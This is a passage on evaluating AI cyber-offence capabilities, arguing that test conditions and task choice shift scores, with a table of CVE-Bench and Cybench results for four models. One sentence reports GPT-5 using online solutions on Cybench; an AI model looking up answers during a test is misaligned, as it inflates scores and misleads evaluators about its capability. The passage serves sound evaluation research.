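For comparing developers, the choice between a battery and a range matters less than having the same people test the same checkpoints, with the same number of attempts and the same treatment of safeguards. When one evaluator ran both designs under fixed conditions, GLM-5.2's lag differed by only one closed release, and the open models ranked in the same order. Changing the number of attempts can move a score from 10% to 72%. A better setup more than doubled one model's score, and testing a different checkpoint reversed a public conclusion about two leading companies.

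Test design matters more when a test is too easy or too hard for the models, or when the reader wants to know whether a model can carry out a complete attack.

The choice of tasks within a design can matter just as much. CAISI ran several models from 2025 on two component batteries:

| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 66.7% | 46.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5% | 40.0% |
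| gpt-oss | 42.2% | 49.5% |

OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4 are level on attacking web applications, but GPT-5 leads by 27 points on CTFs. The online solutions that CAISI found GPT-5 using on Cybench could account for at most 7.5 of those points. The two lower-scoring models, from Moonshot and OpenAI, swap places between the two batteries, although gaps of eight to ten points on batteries this small could be chance. An evaluator with only one of these batteries would have reported either a tie between OpenAI and Anthropic or a clear lead for OpenAI.
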